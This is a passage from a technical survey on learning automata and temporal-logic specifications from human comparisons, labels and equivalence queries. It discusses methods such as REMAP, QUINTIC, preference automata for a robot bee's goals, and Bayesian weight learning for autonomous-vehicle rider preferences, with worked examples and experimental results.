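Shah and colleagues also tested the Tomita languages, a common benchmark of seven small automata. They designed the preferences by hand to carry information about the automaton. For instance, the teacher preferred whichever of two rejected words took longer to reach a state from which no continuation could be accepted. The table shows the average number of questions when a label had a weight of 8 and a comparison a weight of 1. The last two columns multiply these numbers by the weights and leave out equivalence queries, which both methods used equally often.

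| Language | Labels, without comparisons | Labels, with comparisons | Comparisons | Cost without comparisons | Cost with comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 29 | 28 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 3.5 | 8.1 | 56 | 36 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 2.7 | 15.9 | 58 | 38 |
| 4 | 16.6 | 6.8 | 84.3 | 133 | 139 |
| 5 | 11.4 | 4.2 | 9.1 | 91 | 43 |
| 6 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 4.1 | 54 | 47 |
| 7 | 18.7 | 12.2 | 78.7 | 150 | 176 |

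Comparisons more than halved the cost for language 5, but raised it for languages 4 and 7, the two that needed the most labels, even though a label cost eight times as much as a comparison.

Language 4 forbids more than two zeros in a row. When Shah and colleagues raised the limit to four zeros, which takes six states, the learner asked for 23.6 labels and 218.6 comparisons, with the two kinds of query weighted as before. Few people would answer that many questions to convey one short rule. In another test, on automata that check whether a word's length is a multiple of some number, the learner needed only 11.3 labels and 31.4 comparisons at 40 states, but it also used 22.6 equivalence queries, which Shah and colleagues describe as highly informative.

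### Learning the structure from comparisons

Only a few methods learn the structure of a specification mainly from comparisons, and most of them produce automata rather than formulas. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) presents REMAP, an adaptation of L\* that uses comparisons instead of labels.

In L\*, two beginnings of a word lead to different states if some continuation gives them different verdicts. Under the dryer rule, a robot may charge at once but not straight after stepping on water, so "nothing yet" and "water" lead to different states. L\* learns this by asking for the verdicts on "charge" and "water, charge". REMAP asks the teacher to compare the two instead, and the strict preference shows that their verdicts differ. If the teacher then calls "charge" and "water, dryer, charge" equally good, their verdicts are the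 same. Enough of these comparisons determine the states and the transitions between them, but leave the verdicts as unknowns.

If a word can only be acceptable or unacceptable, a single strict preference also reveals the verdict on each word, since the preferred one must be acceptable and the other unacceptable. With more than two verdicts, the order may not be enough to determine them. For example, if there are five possible verdicts and the comparisons have shown three levels, there are ten ways to assign verdicts to levels that preserve the order. REMAP settles this with equivalence queries in which the teacher also gives the correct verdict for each counterexample.

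REMAP can find the boundary between accepted and rejected words because it assumes that the teacher is indifferent between any two words with the same verdict. A rider who prefers one legal stop to another violates this assumption, and a two-verdict version would classify the stop she likes less as illegal. Shah and colleagues allow such preferences, so they need labels.

If the teacher meets the assumption, REMAP provably finds the smallest correct automaton. It makes at most n + k − 1 equivalence queries, where n is the number of states and k the number of grades. Hsiung and colleagues tested it on 14 simulated tasks, such as delivering coffee and mail or gathering materials in the right order. With exact equivalence queries, it learned the correct automaton every time. It used about 0.21 N ln N comparisons for N different words. For 1,000 words, that is roughly 1,460 comparisons, while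 L\* would use 1,000 labels.

*Learning Quantitative Automata Modulo Theories* (Hsiung, Chaudhuri and Biswas, 2024), from the same group, also shows that when a word's value is the sum of its steps' rewards, comparisons may not reveal whether two steps earn the same reward. Suppose one step raises a word's value from 1 to 2 and another raises a different word's value from 3 to 5. If the second step instead raised the value from 3 to 4, the two rewards would be equal, but the four words would still rank in the same order. The paper's algorithm, QUINTIC, guesses which rewards are equal, builds an automaton and backtracks when an equivalence query returns a counterexample. It learned all 25 test automata, though comparisons alone could not have determined whether every guess was right.

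Two other methods learn something else. Rahmani and Fu learn an order over several goals. *PALS*, by Fishell, Kouteili and colleagues, uses a preference oracle to learn strategies for games, but takes the temporal logic safety rules as input.

No published method seems to search over whole STL or LTLf formulas using only comparisons. Scoring each structure by how well its weighted robustness fits the answers would be a poor way to build one. Karagulle and colleagues showed that "φ or φ" can fit more rankings than φ, so the search would tend to favour repeated conditions that have nothing to do with the task. It would also have the threshold problem, since formulas that accept different trajectories can rank them identically.

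### What a yes/no answer adds

Methods that learn formulas from labels show what comparisons leave out. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026), the learner lists all LTLf formulas up to a certain size that fit the labels so far. It picks one as its hypothesis and another as a rival, constructs a word that satisfies only one of them, and requests a label of acceptable or unacceptable for that word. Either label rules out one of the two, along with every other listed formula that misclassifies the word.

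In their example, a robot has to deliver each object before it picks up the next. At one point, the hypothesis requires only that every pickup has a later delivery, while the rival is the correct rule. The learner asks about "pickup, pickup, deliver". The user rejects it, which refutes the hypothesis.

A comparison might not have helped here. If the user had compared the double pickup with "pickup, deliver", she would have preferred "pickup, deliver". Of the two words, the correct rule accepts only the one she prefers and the hypothesis accepts both, so her answer is compatible with either formula. The correct rule is a stricter version of the hypothesis, as with the three-metre and two-metre thresholds. To refute the hypothesis with a comparison, the learner would need a word that both formulas reject, such as a pickup with no delivery, and the user would have to rank it at least as high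 as the double pickup.

Roy and Huang also avoid equivalence queries. If the learner finds no word that separates its hypothesis from a rival formula, the two are equivalent, and it drops the rival without a query. When no rivals are left, the hypothesis is correct, provided the right formula was within the size limit. They tested 36 target formulas with a simulated teacher. When the learner compared its hypothesis with every rival, it found a correct formula in all 180 runs. It needed an average of 16.2 labels when it could ask about any word, and 12.5 when it could ask only about behaviour possible in a simulated environment. Both averages include the labels given at the start, up to ten per run. The largest targets took about 21 labels, although the search generated up to 5.1 million formulas.

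These results assume a teacher who never mislabels a word and a size limit set just above the target's size. Raising the limit by one for a target of the largest size increased the number of generated formulas to 31.4 million.

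## How is an automaton learned that ranks several temporal goals?

The robot bee's owner has four goals for its trip round the garden and can't rank two of them against each other, so classifying trips only as acceptable or unacceptable can't represent what she wants.

| Goal | What the bee pollinates | Ranks above |
|---|---|---|
| Best | tulips first, then at least one other kind | all the others |
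| Tulips only | tulips and nothing else | worst |
| Mixed | two or more kinds, beginning with daisies or orchids | worst |
| Worst | nothing, only daisies, or only orchids | none |

Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu (2022) introduced this garden in *Probabilistic Planning with Partially Ordered Preferences over Temporal Goals*, and they explain that tulips come first because they have a shorter life span. They give two general reasons why a preference order can have gaps. Some outcomes, such as the quality of an apple and that of a banana, lack a common standard of comparison, so the person has no preference between them. In other cases the robot has to act before it knows the whole order, for example because it has lost contact with a server, and the person may have a preference that the robot hasn't learned.

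### The preference automaton

A *preference automaton* (PDFA) reads a word in the same way as a DFA, but in place of accepting states it has a set of ranks with a partial order, and a function that gives each state its rank. To compare two words, run the automaton on each and look at the ranks of the states where they end:

- if the ranks are the same, the words are equally good;
- if one rank is above the other, the word with the higher rank is better;
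- if neither rank is above the other, the words cannot be compared.

The garden needs six states. The letters t, d and o stand for pollinating a tulip, a daisy and an orchid.

| State | Flowers so far | Rank | After t | After d | After o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | worst | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 1 | only tulips | tulips only | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | tulips first, then others | best | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | only daisies | worst | 4 | 3 | 4 |
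| 4 | several kinds, tulips not first | mixed | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | only orchids | worst | 4 | 4 | 5 |

States 0, 3 and 5 have the same rank, but the automaton has to keep them separate. If the bee has visited only daisies, another daisy leaves it with the worst outcome, whereas a daisy after an orchid raises the outcome to "mixed". The states therefore have to record whatever could affect the rank later.

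An engineer who already knows the goals can write each one as a formula and build the automaton from the formulas. A word may satisfy several formulas, so *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments* (2024) compares words by the best formulas each one satisfies. One word is at least as good as another if each of the first word's best formulas is at least as good as some best formula of the second. *Sequential Decision Making in Stochastic Games with Incomplete Preferences over Temporal Objectives* (2025) uses the same kind of automaton for games and places the order directly on the states.

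A gap in the order also affects planning. Rain or the bird may keep the bee from the best outcome, so the planner has to compare probabilities. For each goal, Rahmani and colleagues calculate the chance of achieving that goal or a better one. One plan beats another if none of these chances is lower and at least one is higher. Suppose three plans each achieve the best outcome half the time. The other half of the time, the first ends with tulips only, the second with mixed and the third with the worst outcome. The first two plans both beat the third, but neither beats the other because the order doesn't rank tulips only against mixed. The planner therefore returns a set of unbeaten plans, and someone still has to choose among them.

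### From answers to a tree

Rahmani and Fu learn the automaton when nobody has written down the goals or their order. Their algorithm starts from a fixed list of comparisons, each answered "better", "equally good" or "cannot be compared", and has four steps:

1. Link every two words that the owner called equally good. Words connected by a chain of links form a group, and each group becomes a rank.
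2. If she preferred some word in one group to some word in another, place the first group above the second. Transitivity supplies the rest of the order.
3. Build a *prefix tree*, which has one state for every beginning of a word in the data, including the empty word ε. A state gets a rank if its word appears in a comparison, and otherwise has none for now.
4. Go through the states from the shortest word to the longest, and try to merge each one with the earlier states in turn. Keep the first merge that doesn't put two different ranks in one state. If every merge fails, the state stays separate.

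One merge can force others. If two merged states both have a transition on the letter a, the states those transitions lead to must also merge, because each state in a deterministic automaton has only one next state for each letter.

In these steps, the answer "cannot be compared" only adds its two words to the tree. The algorithm treats two groups as incomparable by default if no chain of preferences connects them, whether the owner said so or nobody asked her. Similarly, it gives two words different ranks unless a chain of "equally good" answers connects them. The algorithm therefore can't distinguish an owner with no preference from one whose preference is missing from the data.

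### A rejected merge and an accepted one

Rahmani and Fu illustrate the algorithm with words made of the letters a and b. The true automaton has four states, which record whether the word has an odd or even number of each letter. Its ranks are blue (both even), green (both odd) and orange (one odd, one even). Blue and green rank above orange but can't be compared with each other. The algorithm is given only a set of comparisons, whose prefix tree has 15 states.

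The learner first tries to merge a with ε. Only a has a rank, orange, so there is no immediate conflict. But when the automaton reads the letter a, ε leads to a and a leads to aa, so merging them would force aa into the same state. The learner rejects the merge because aa is blue, which conflicts with a's orange.

Two steps later, the learner tries to merge aa with ε. Both can be followed by b, so b and aab must also merge, and then bb and aabb for the same reason. Both bb and aabb are blue, and no other conflict arises, so the learner keeps the merge. The merge is correct because aa and ε both have an even number of each letter.

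Incomparable ranks can also block a merge. If a and b were merged, aa and ba would have to be merged too, but aa is blue and ba is green. The algorithm eventually reduces the 15 states to four, and the learned automaton is equivalent to the true one.

### Why the smallest automaton is hard to find

Many automata can fit the same comparisons, so it is natural to look for the smallest. Rahmani and Fu prove that deciding whether any preference automaton with at most k states fits a given set of comparisons is *NP-complete*. A proposed automaton is therefore easy to check, but no polynomial-time algorithm solves the problem for every data set unless P = NP.

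The easy half of the proof is to run every word through the proposed automaton and compare the resulting ranks with the answers. For the hard half, they start from a problem already known to be NP-hard: given a list of accepted words and a list of rejected words, decide whether a DFA with at most k states fits both. They turn the lists into comparisons:

- any two accepted words are equally good;
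- any two rejected words are equally good;
- every accepted word is better than every rejected word.

Giving the accepting states of a DFA that fits the lists a high rank and its other states a low rank turns it into a preference automaton. Conversely, any preference automaton that fits these comparisons must give all the accepted words one rank and all the rejected words a lower one. Making the higher-ranked states accepting turns it into a DFA with the same number of states. A fast method for learning from comparisons would therefore also solve the older problem of fitting a DFA to the lists.

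The merging algorithm avoids this difficulty because it does not guarantee finding the smallest automaton for every data set. It runs in polynomial time, but it may keep an early merge that looks harmless and later turns out to be a mistake.

### A sample that guarantees the right answer

Rahmani and Fu prove that the algorithm returns the smallest correct automaton if the comparisons form a *characteristic sample*. The definition takes the shortest word that leads to each state of the true automaton, together with all the words made by adding one letter to these. It has four conditions:

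1. All these words appear in the prefix tree, so the data cover every transition.
2. If one of the shortest words and any other word in this collection lead to different states, the data contain a continuation after which they have different ranks, and the answers show the difference.
3. Every state is the end point of some word in the comparisons.
4. The answers, combined with transitivity, establish every tie and every strict preference among the words in the data.

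Such a sample can be quite small. For the garden, these 21 words are enough:

| Rank | Words |
|---|---|
| Best | td, to, tdd, tdo, tdt |
| Tulips only | t, tt |
| Mixed | do, dt, od, ot, ddo, dod, doo, dot, ood |
| Worst | ε, d, o, dd, oo |

The sample needs 22 answers: 17 "equally good" answers to link the words within each group, four strict preferences to put the groups in order, and one "cannot be compared" answer for the two middle goals. The algorithm does not need the "cannot be compared" answer, but the definition requires it. The words ddo and ood are there for the second condition. For instance, dd and ε both have the worst rank, but adding an orchid gives ddo, which is mixed, and o, which still has the worst rank.

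Choosing these words requires knowing the automaton. For the same reason, a user can't check whether her answers form a characteristic sample.

### How many comparisons random words need

Rahmani and Fu tested the algorithm on random words from the garden, with a program that answered the comparisons according to the true automaton. They compared each word with a third of the others in one experiment and with half in a second. They generated ten samples of each size. The table shows how often the algorithm found the correct automaton. The numbers of comparisons are calculated assuming that each comparison counts for both words. They would be higher if Rahmani and Fu drew partners for each word separately.

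| Words | Comparisons, one third | Correct, one third | Comparisons, half | Correct, half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 408 | 1 of 10 | 612 | 1 of 10 |
| 100 | 1,650 | 3 of 10 | 2,475 | 3 of 10 |
| 200 | 6,633 | 6 of 10 | 9,950 | 9 of 10 |
| 400 | 26,600 | 4 of 10 | 39,900 | 10 of 10 |
| 700 | 81,550 | 9 of 10 | 122,325 | 10 of 10 |

A person could not realistically give this many answers, since at ten seconds each, 9,950 comparisons would take about 28 hours and 81,550 would take more than 220. The riders in the stop-sign study judged fifty pairs each. Even the smallest sample here needs about eight times as many, and it gave the correct automaton in only one of ten attempts. The algorithm itself was fast enough to be practical, taking less than a second for 200 words and at most about 40 seconds for 700.

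When samples had at least 300 words and each word was compared with a third of its possible partners, every sample that wasn't characteristic failed only the fourth condition. The goal "tulips only" is a likely cause. The only words with that rank are t, tt, ttt and so on. Long runs of tulips rarely occur at random, so even a large sample contains just a few of these words. If no chain of "equally good" answers connects them, the algorithm splits them into two ranks. More comparisons per word make a missing connection less likely, which would explain why comparing each word with half of its possible partners worked so much better.

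Choosing the pairs deliberately would remove this problem. One could keep one word from each rank found so far and compare every new word with those. With four ranks, that takes at most four comparisons per word, or fewer than 800 for 200 words, though this would still take a person more than two hours. In the second experiment, the one 200-word sample that wasn't characteristic failed only the fourth condition, so this scheme would have made all ten samples characteristic with less than a tenth of the comparisons.

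Rahmani and Fu's algorithm does not select its own questions, a capability they leave to future work. It also has to start again whenever a new answer arrives.

### A learner that chooses its comparisons

REMAP, the method of Hsiung and colleagues from the previous section, does choose its own questions, but it assumes that the teacher can either rank any two words or call them equal, so it can't represent the gap in the garden owner's preferences. It suits ordered grades, such as safe, risky, dangerous and fatal for driving manoeuvres. It learns a *Moore machine*, a DFA that gives each state a grade.

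The learner keeps a table of words in which every entry is an unknown grade. Words that the teacher calls equally good share an unknown, and a strict preference becomes an inequality between two unknowns. There are never more distinct unknowns than grades. Hsiung and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that gives grade 1 to any number of a's followed by a single b, and grade 0 to all other words.

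1. The learner compares ε, a and b. The teacher calls ε and a equal and prefers b. The learner writes x for the grade of ε and a, y for the grade of b, and y > x.
2. Since b has a different grade from ε, it needs a state of its own. The learner adds its continuations ba and bb, which both turn out to be as good as ε.
3. Every transition now leads to one of two known states. A constraint solver finds grades that satisfy the inequality, and with only 0 and 1 available, x has to be 0 and y has to be 1.
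4. The learner presents this two-state automaton to the teacher in an equivalence query. The teacher returns the word bab, which the automaton grades 1, and says that its correct grade is 0.
5. Until now, ba and ε looked like the same state. But adding b to them gives bab, with grade 0, and b, with grade 1. The learner therefore adds "then b" as a second column of the table, which separates them.

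| Word so far | Grade if it ends here | Grade after one more b |
|---|---|---|
| ε | 0 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 0 |
| ba | 0 | 0 |

The three different rows are the three states of the correct automaton, and the teacher confirms it.

The limit of n + k − 1 equivalence queries, for n states and k grades, holds because every counterexample reveals at least one new state or settles the value of one more grade. The learner begins with one state and no settled grades, so there can be at most (n − 1) + k counterexamples. If the longest counterexample has m letters, the number of words in the table grows at most in proportion to mn², for a fixed alphabet and set of grades. The learner sorts these words with a standard sorting algorithm in which the teacher makes each comparison, so the number of comparisons grows as mn² ln(mn²).

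### Reward machines

The targets in REMAP's 14 test tasks were *reward machines*, automata that give a reward on each transition. Researchers use them in reinforcement learning when the reward for an action depends on what happened earlier. For example, a robot might earn a reward at a desk only if it has already picked up some paper. REMAP learned a Moore machine for each task, and a standard conversion turned it into a reward machine.

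The comparisons in these tests differ from the ones people usually make. REMAP's teacher compares words only by the grade of the state where each one ends. In the example above, if b completes a task and earns a reward of 1, the teacher prefers b to ba because the extra step in ba earns nothing. A person watching both recordings would see the robot complete the task in each and might well call them equal.

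*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) shows how to learn a reward machine without comparisons, using recorded states and information about the policy of someone who already performs the task. The learner doesn't observe rewards or labels, and its active version queries for extensions of particular trajectories. This method requires a competent performer, which comparisons were meant to avoid.

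### When the value of a word is a sum

QUINTIC, the later method of Hsiung and colleagues, can compare whole words. The user specifies how a word's value depends on the states it passes through. The value may be the sum of the states' numbers, a sum in which later numbers count for less, a product, or only the grade of the last state, as in REMAP.

To build states, the learner has to know whether two steps earn the same reward. Suppose that one step extends word P to P⁺ and another extends Q to Q⁺, and that values are plain sums. The learner can try two tests:

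- Compare P with Q, and P⁺ with Q⁺. If P is no better than Q but P⁺ is better than Q⁺, the first step earned more. If both pairs are ties, the steps earned the same.
- Compare each word with its own extension. If the first step improved its word and the second didn't, the first step earned more.

Both tests fail if P is better than Q, P⁺ is better than Q⁺, and both steps improved their words, as in the example in the previous section. If later rewards count for less, the first test works only when P and Q have the same length.

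In such cases, QUINTIC guesses by using a solver to look for the assignment with the most equal rewards that is compatible with the answers, because more equalities usually mean fewer states. The learner also limits how many guesses it may make in a row, and raises the limit by one only after all guesses within it have failed. This ensures that the search eventually reaches the smallest correct automaton. When Hsiung and colleagues removed the limit, the search never ended for some of the targets whose values were products.

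On average, QUINTIC needed at least as many comparisons as REMAP for every target, partly because wrong guesses add words to its table. The number of equivalence queries varied by target. For the targets with the most uncertain equalities, it typically made at most 50 guesses, but the solver could take a long time over them.

### Who could answer an equivalence query

In all the tests of REMAP and QUINTIC, the teacher was a program that contained the correct automaton. It could compare the learner's automaton with its own, find a word on which they differed, and report that word's correct value. Non-expert users can't be expected to do this, so Roy and Huang avoid queries that require it.

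A person could answer an approximate version of the question by checking random words. For REMAP's *k*th equivalence query, Hsiung and colleagues prove that it is enough to check

(1/ε)(ln(1/d) + k ln 2)

words, rounded up, where ε now stands for the acceptable error rate and d for the acceptable chance of exceeding it. With both set at 5%, the first query needs 74 words and the ninth needs 185. An automaton with six states and four grades may need nine queries, or up to 1,167 words in total, although each check can stop as soon as it finds a mistake. In the experiments, the learned reward machines were correct more often as the teacher checked more words per query, and for every task the chance of a correct one approached 1.

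The person would have to say for each word whether the predicted grade is right, and give the correct grade if it isn't. These are label questions, so a method designed to work from comparisons would need hundreds of labels. QUINTIC's questions are even harder to answer when the teacher has to give the correct value of a counterexample, since few people could say that a trajectory is worth exactly 7. The teacher can instead say only that the predicted value is wrong. In the tests, these weaker answers didn't necessarily lead to more guesses, but they tended to increase solver time.

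The guarantee also covers only words like those the person checks. Hsiung and colleagues drew each letter at random, but a random sequence of events seldom completes a long task in the right order. An automaton could therefore pass the check and still be wrong about the trajectories that matter most. Drawing the words from a robot's actual behaviour would make the check more relevant.

Hsiung and colleagues also define a weaker equivalence, under which the learned automaton must order every pair of words correctly but need not give them the right grades. They don't use it in their analysis. It would suit a person better, because she could test the automaton by comparing new pairs of trajectories and checking whether it predicts her answers.

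## What happens when answers are noisy or contradict each other?

A rider may say she prefers stop A to stop B, B to C, and C to A. No scoring formula can fit all three answers, because A would have to score higher than itself. Such a cycle can arise even if her preferences are consistent. If she ranks the stops A, B, C and each answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, she will produce a cycle 9% of the time. If she has no preference and picks at random, she will produce one 25% of the time.

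### Finding the cause of a conflict

Answers can also conflict with a particular formula without forming a cycle. There are three possible causes, and each has its own test.

| Why no weights fit all the answers | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The person made a mistake or changed her mind | Ask the same question again | Allow for errors, or collect more answers |
| She prefers a trajectory that breaks the rule | Check the sign of each trajectory's robustness | Set the pair aside and keep the rule |
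| The formula can't produce her order | Find the best possible fit with an exact solver | Rewrite the formula |

Repeating questions makes it possible to estimate a person's error rate. If each answer has an independent chance e of being wrong, two answers to the same question will differ with probability 2e(1 − e). A person who contradicts herself on 18% of repeated questions therefore has an error rate of about 10%. Karagulle and colleagues repeated the whole question set in their stop-sign study to measure consistency. If a person contradicts herself because she changed her mind, rather than by random error, her early answers will agree with each other and so will her late ones.

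Repeating questions can also show whether a cycle is real. Fang and colleagues describe a property of the Bradley–Terry model called strong stochastic transitivity. Under this property, if a person chooses A over B 80% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, she must choose A over C at least 80% of the time. If she keeps choosing C over A instead, no set of scores can represent her preferences.

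An engineer can do the sign check with the answers already collected, by looking for pairs in which the preferred trajectory has negative robustness and the other has positive robustness.

Suppose the exact method of Karagulle and colleagues proves that no weights order more than 33 of 35 pairs correctly. If the answers contain no cycle, break no rules and stay the same when the questions are repeated, the formula is probably too restrictive. For example, a person who consistently ranks the four trajectories from Karagulle and colleagues in the order 1, 4, 2, 3 needs "φ or φ" instead of φ. A more flexible formula also fits mistakes more easily, so it is best to repeat the questions before rewriting the formula. If the solver runs out of time at 33 pairs without proving an upper limit, that is not evidence against the formula.

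### Dropping an answer or compromising

Maximising the number of correctly ordered pairs discards as few answers as possible. In the cycle where A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, the orders ABC, BCA and CAB each agree with two of the three answers. Because they tie, the choice of which answer to drop may depend on the solver's starting point or a penalty on large weights. If the formula can produce only one of these orders, the way the engineer wrote it determines which answer is dropped.

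The Bradley–Terry model handles the cycle differently. If the three stops have scores a, b and c, the probability of her answers is

σ(a − b) σ(b − c) σ(c − a), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

The three score differences add up to zero and log σ is concave, so the product is largest when all three differences are zero. The model therefore gives the stops equal scores and assigns a probability of 1/2 to each choice between two of them.

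More answers can separate the scores, but the new scores may contradict some of the rider's other answers. Suppose she compares A and B three more times and always chooses A. The best Bradley–Terry fit now scores A about 1.57 higher than B, with C exactly halfway between them. It predicts that she will choose A over B 83% of the time, but it also ranks A over C and C over B, contradicting her only answer about each of those pairs. Counting would put C either first or last, since both rankings agree with five of the six answers, while putting C in the middle agrees with only four.

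### Assigning probabilities to the weights

The main method that allows for errors while keeping the guarantees of temporal logic is Bayesian. Karagulle, Ozay and colleagues (2024) presented it in *Incorporating Logic in Online Preference Learning for Safe Personalization of Autonomous Vehicles*. They also wanted to shorten the questionnaire, because riders in the earlier study had found fifty questions tiring. Their method has five steps:

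1. Draw M sets of positive weights at random and give each a probability of 1/M.
2. Choose the pair of trajectories whose comparison should reduce the uncertainty about the weights most.
3. Ask the rider which trajectory she prefers.
4. Update the probability of every set of weights.
5. Repeat from step 2 until one set reaches a probability of 99%, the question limit is reached or no pairs remain. Return the most likely set.

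The probability of an answer comes from the Bradley–Terry model, with weighted robustness r as the score:

P(A preferred to B | w) = σ(r(A, w) − r(B, w)).

Bayes' rule then gives the update:

new P(w) = P(answer | w) × old P(w) / total,

where the total is the sum of the numerators over all M sets, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

In the delivery robot example, weights of (1, 1) on clearance and punctuality favour B, the balanced trip, while weights of (1, 3) favour A, the trip with more clearance. Suppose these are the only two candidate weightings, each has a prior probability of one half, and the customer answers wrongly 10% of the time whichever weighting is correct.

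Each time she chooses the trip with more clearance, the odds of (1, 3) rise by a factor of 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each time she chooses the balanced trip, they fall by the same factor. If she makes four independent comparisons and chooses more clearance in three of them, the odds are 9 × 9 × 9 / 9 = 81:1, or about 98.8% probability. The method does not have to discard the contrary answer, which lowers the odds from 729:1 to 81:1. With an error rate of 25%, each answer would change the odds by a factor of only 3, so the same four answers would give odds of 9:1.

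### Choosing the next question

To choose a question, the method measures uncertainty by the entropy −Σ P(w) log P(w), which is highest when all the candidates are equally likely. For every remaining pair, it calculates the entropy that would follow each possible answer and averages these values, weighted by the probability of each answer. It then asks about the pair with the lowest average.

A question provides no information if all the candidates predict the same answer with the same probability. It provides little if they predict different answers but each gives the rider nearly even odds of choosing either option. With two equally likely candidates that predict opposite answers, a question with a 10% error rate provides about 0.53 bits of information, and one with a 40% error rate provides about 0.03. The method therefore tends to choose comparisons that have low error rates and for which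 the candidates predict different answers.

Choosing the best single question each time doesn't always produce the best questionnaire, but when answers contain no errors, a known theorem guarantees that the result is within a constant factor of the best. Karagulle and colleagues point out that this guarantee no longer applies to their model once answers can be wrong. They could obtain a different guarantee by allowing repeated questions, but their algorithm removes each question after asking it. This saves the rider's time, but it also means the questionnaire never measures her consistency directly.

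### Why weight size and noise are inseparable

A more general model would include a parameter β for how decisive the person is:

P(A preferred to B | w) = σ(β (r(A, w) − r(B, w))).

Multiplying all the root weights by 10 has the same effect on these probabilities as multiplying β by 10. Comparisons can therefore determine only the product of β and the scale of the weights, so we can't tell from them whether a hesitant person has small weights or a low β.

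The weights (0.1, 0.3), (1, 3) and (10, 30) all rank the trip with more clearance first of the two delivery trips. With β fixed at 1, they give probabilities of 52%, 73% and 99.995% that the customer will choose it. If she chooses it every time, the largest weights become the most likely, even though all three pairs represent the same preference. The 10% error rate in the worked example corresponds to multiplying both candidates by about 2.2.

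One solution is to fix the largest root weight at 1 and estimate β from the answers. Karagulle and colleagues instead keep β at 1 and enlarge the root weights until the smallest difference between the scores of any pair, under any candidate, reaches a chosen value Δ. The probability of an answer that contradicts a candidate is then at most

u = 1 / (1 + exp(Δ)).

For example, Δ = 0.575 gives u = 36%. This number is an assumption about the rider and is not learned from her answers.

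It is also an upper limit for the closest pair, not an average error rate. If another pair's scores differ by 20 times as much, the rider has only about a 1 in 100,000 chance, under the model, of choosing the lower-scoring trajectory. If she picks it by accident, the correct weights may lose nearly all their probability. Christiano and colleagues assume that people answer at random 10% of the time. That assumption would limit the damage, because every answer would then have a probability of at least 5%.

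Repeated choices of illegal trajectories also make small weights look more likely, although they don't show how the rider ranks the legal ones. Suppose a legal trajectory scores 1 and an illegal one scores −1. The model gives a 12% chance that the rider will choose the illegal one, but if all the weights were a tenth as large, the chance would be 45%. The counting method avoids this problem because such a pair is an error under any weights. A Bayesian learner should remove these pairs before updating. Karagulle and colleagues avoid the problem by showing only trajectories that satisfy the formula.

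### The bound on disagreements

The most likely weights may not be the ones that agree with the most answers, because the size of each score difference matters too. Karagulle and colleagues give a lower bound on how often the two sets of weights agree with each other over the questions asked:

agreement ≥ 1 − log(1 − u) / log(u).

The proof considers L answers and supposes that the best-agreeing weights fit all of them, each with the lowest allowed probability, 1 − u. Under these weights, the answers together have probability (1 − u)ᴸ. Other weights that disagree with N of the answers give the full set a probability of at most uᴺ, even if they assign probability 1 to each remaining answer. They can be at least as likely as the best-agreeing weights only if uᴺ ≥ (1 − u)ᴸ, which means N is at most L log(1 − u) / log(u).

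| u | Guaranteed agreement | Most disagreements in 12 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95.4% | 0 |
| 20% | 86.1% | 1 |
| 36% | 56.3% | 5 |
| 40% | 44.3% | 6 |
| 50% | 0% | 12 |

The bound is weak at the 36% and 40% noise levels used in the experiments. More seriously, the proof doesn't cover contradictory answers, because it assumes that some candidate fits every answer.

The bound can fail without this assumption. Suppose u is 10% and the best-agreeing weights fit nine of ten answers but give the tenth a probability of one in a billion. A rival set of weights gets five of those nine wrong, giving each a probability of 10%, and is almost certain of the other five answers. Its overall probability is about 1 in 100,000, so it is selected. The two sets of weights disagree on six of the ten questions, although the formula guarantees at least 95% agreement. Repairing the proof would require a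 lower limit on the probability the model gives to every answer, such as the one that random answering provides.

### Results with simulated riders

Karagulle and colleagues tested the method on two driving scenarios: a car approaching a stop sign while a pedestrian crosses, and a car overtaking on a highway. Professional racing drivers produced 17 legal trajectories for each scenario, following simple instructions such as "aggressive" or "cautious", which gives 136 possible pairs per scenario. The formulas also included conditions that every reasonable trajectory meets, such as a limit on acceleration, to give the method more weights to adjust.

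In the first experiment, a simulated rider always gave the answer that matched one of the candidate sets of weights. The table compares the method's questions with random ones over 100 runs.

| | Pedestrian, selected | Pedestrian, random | Overtaking, selected | Overtaking, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the correct weights | 98% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Mean number of questions | 18.1 | 37.0 | 10.4 | 26.1 |
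| Median number of questions | 10 | 25.5 | 10 | 24 |

Choosing the questions more than halved the median, but it made little difference to how often the method eventually found the correct weights.

The assumed noise level, u, also affected the results. When u was small, the chosen weights fitted nearly all the answers given but predicted the remaining pairs poorly. Any candidate that contradicted an answer became extremely unlikely, while those that fitted all the answers had almost equal probabilities. The method worked best with u between 32% and 46%, where it needed fewer than 12 questions, even though the true error rate was zero.

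When the simulated rider made errors, the method found the correct weights in 96% of pedestrian runs and 97% of overtaking runs, with at most 12 questions. In the other runs, the chosen weights still agreed with the correct ones on at least 89% of all pairs for pedestrian runs and 79% for overtaking runs. However, the errors followed the model's assumptions. If the correct weights gave an answer a probability p, the simulated rider chose the opposite answer with probability 1.25(1 − p). It was often wrong about close pairs but almost never about clear ones, so the experiment didn't test the accidental slips that do the most damage.

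Another experiment left the correct weights out of the candidate set, which is closer to what happens with a real person. The chosen weights agreed with the simulated rider on 88.2% of all pedestrian pairs and 82.9% of overtaking pairs. Runs ended after an average of 13.4 questions for pedestrian pairs and 10.9 for overtaking pairs, but the limit was 20, so some must have stopped because a candidate reached 99% even though none was correct. The 99% measures how a candidate compares with the other random samples, not the chance that it describes the rider's preferences.

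### Results with people

Eleven people then used the method in a driving simulator. Karagulle and colleagues discarded one participant's overtaking data, which left 21 cases. Each person answered up to 12 questions per scenario, with u set to 36%, and then three validation questions. These compared the learned formula's highest-ranked trajectory with the lowest-ranked, the middle-ranked and a random one.

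The learned weights agreed with 94% of the answers used for learning and 79% of the validation answers (50 of 63). In the 17 cases where the most likely weights reached the 99% threshold, validation agreement was 86% (44 of 51). In the other four cases, the weights predicted 6 of 12 validation answers correctly, which is no better than guessing. Low confidence seems to be a useful warning sign, although four cases are too few to establish this.

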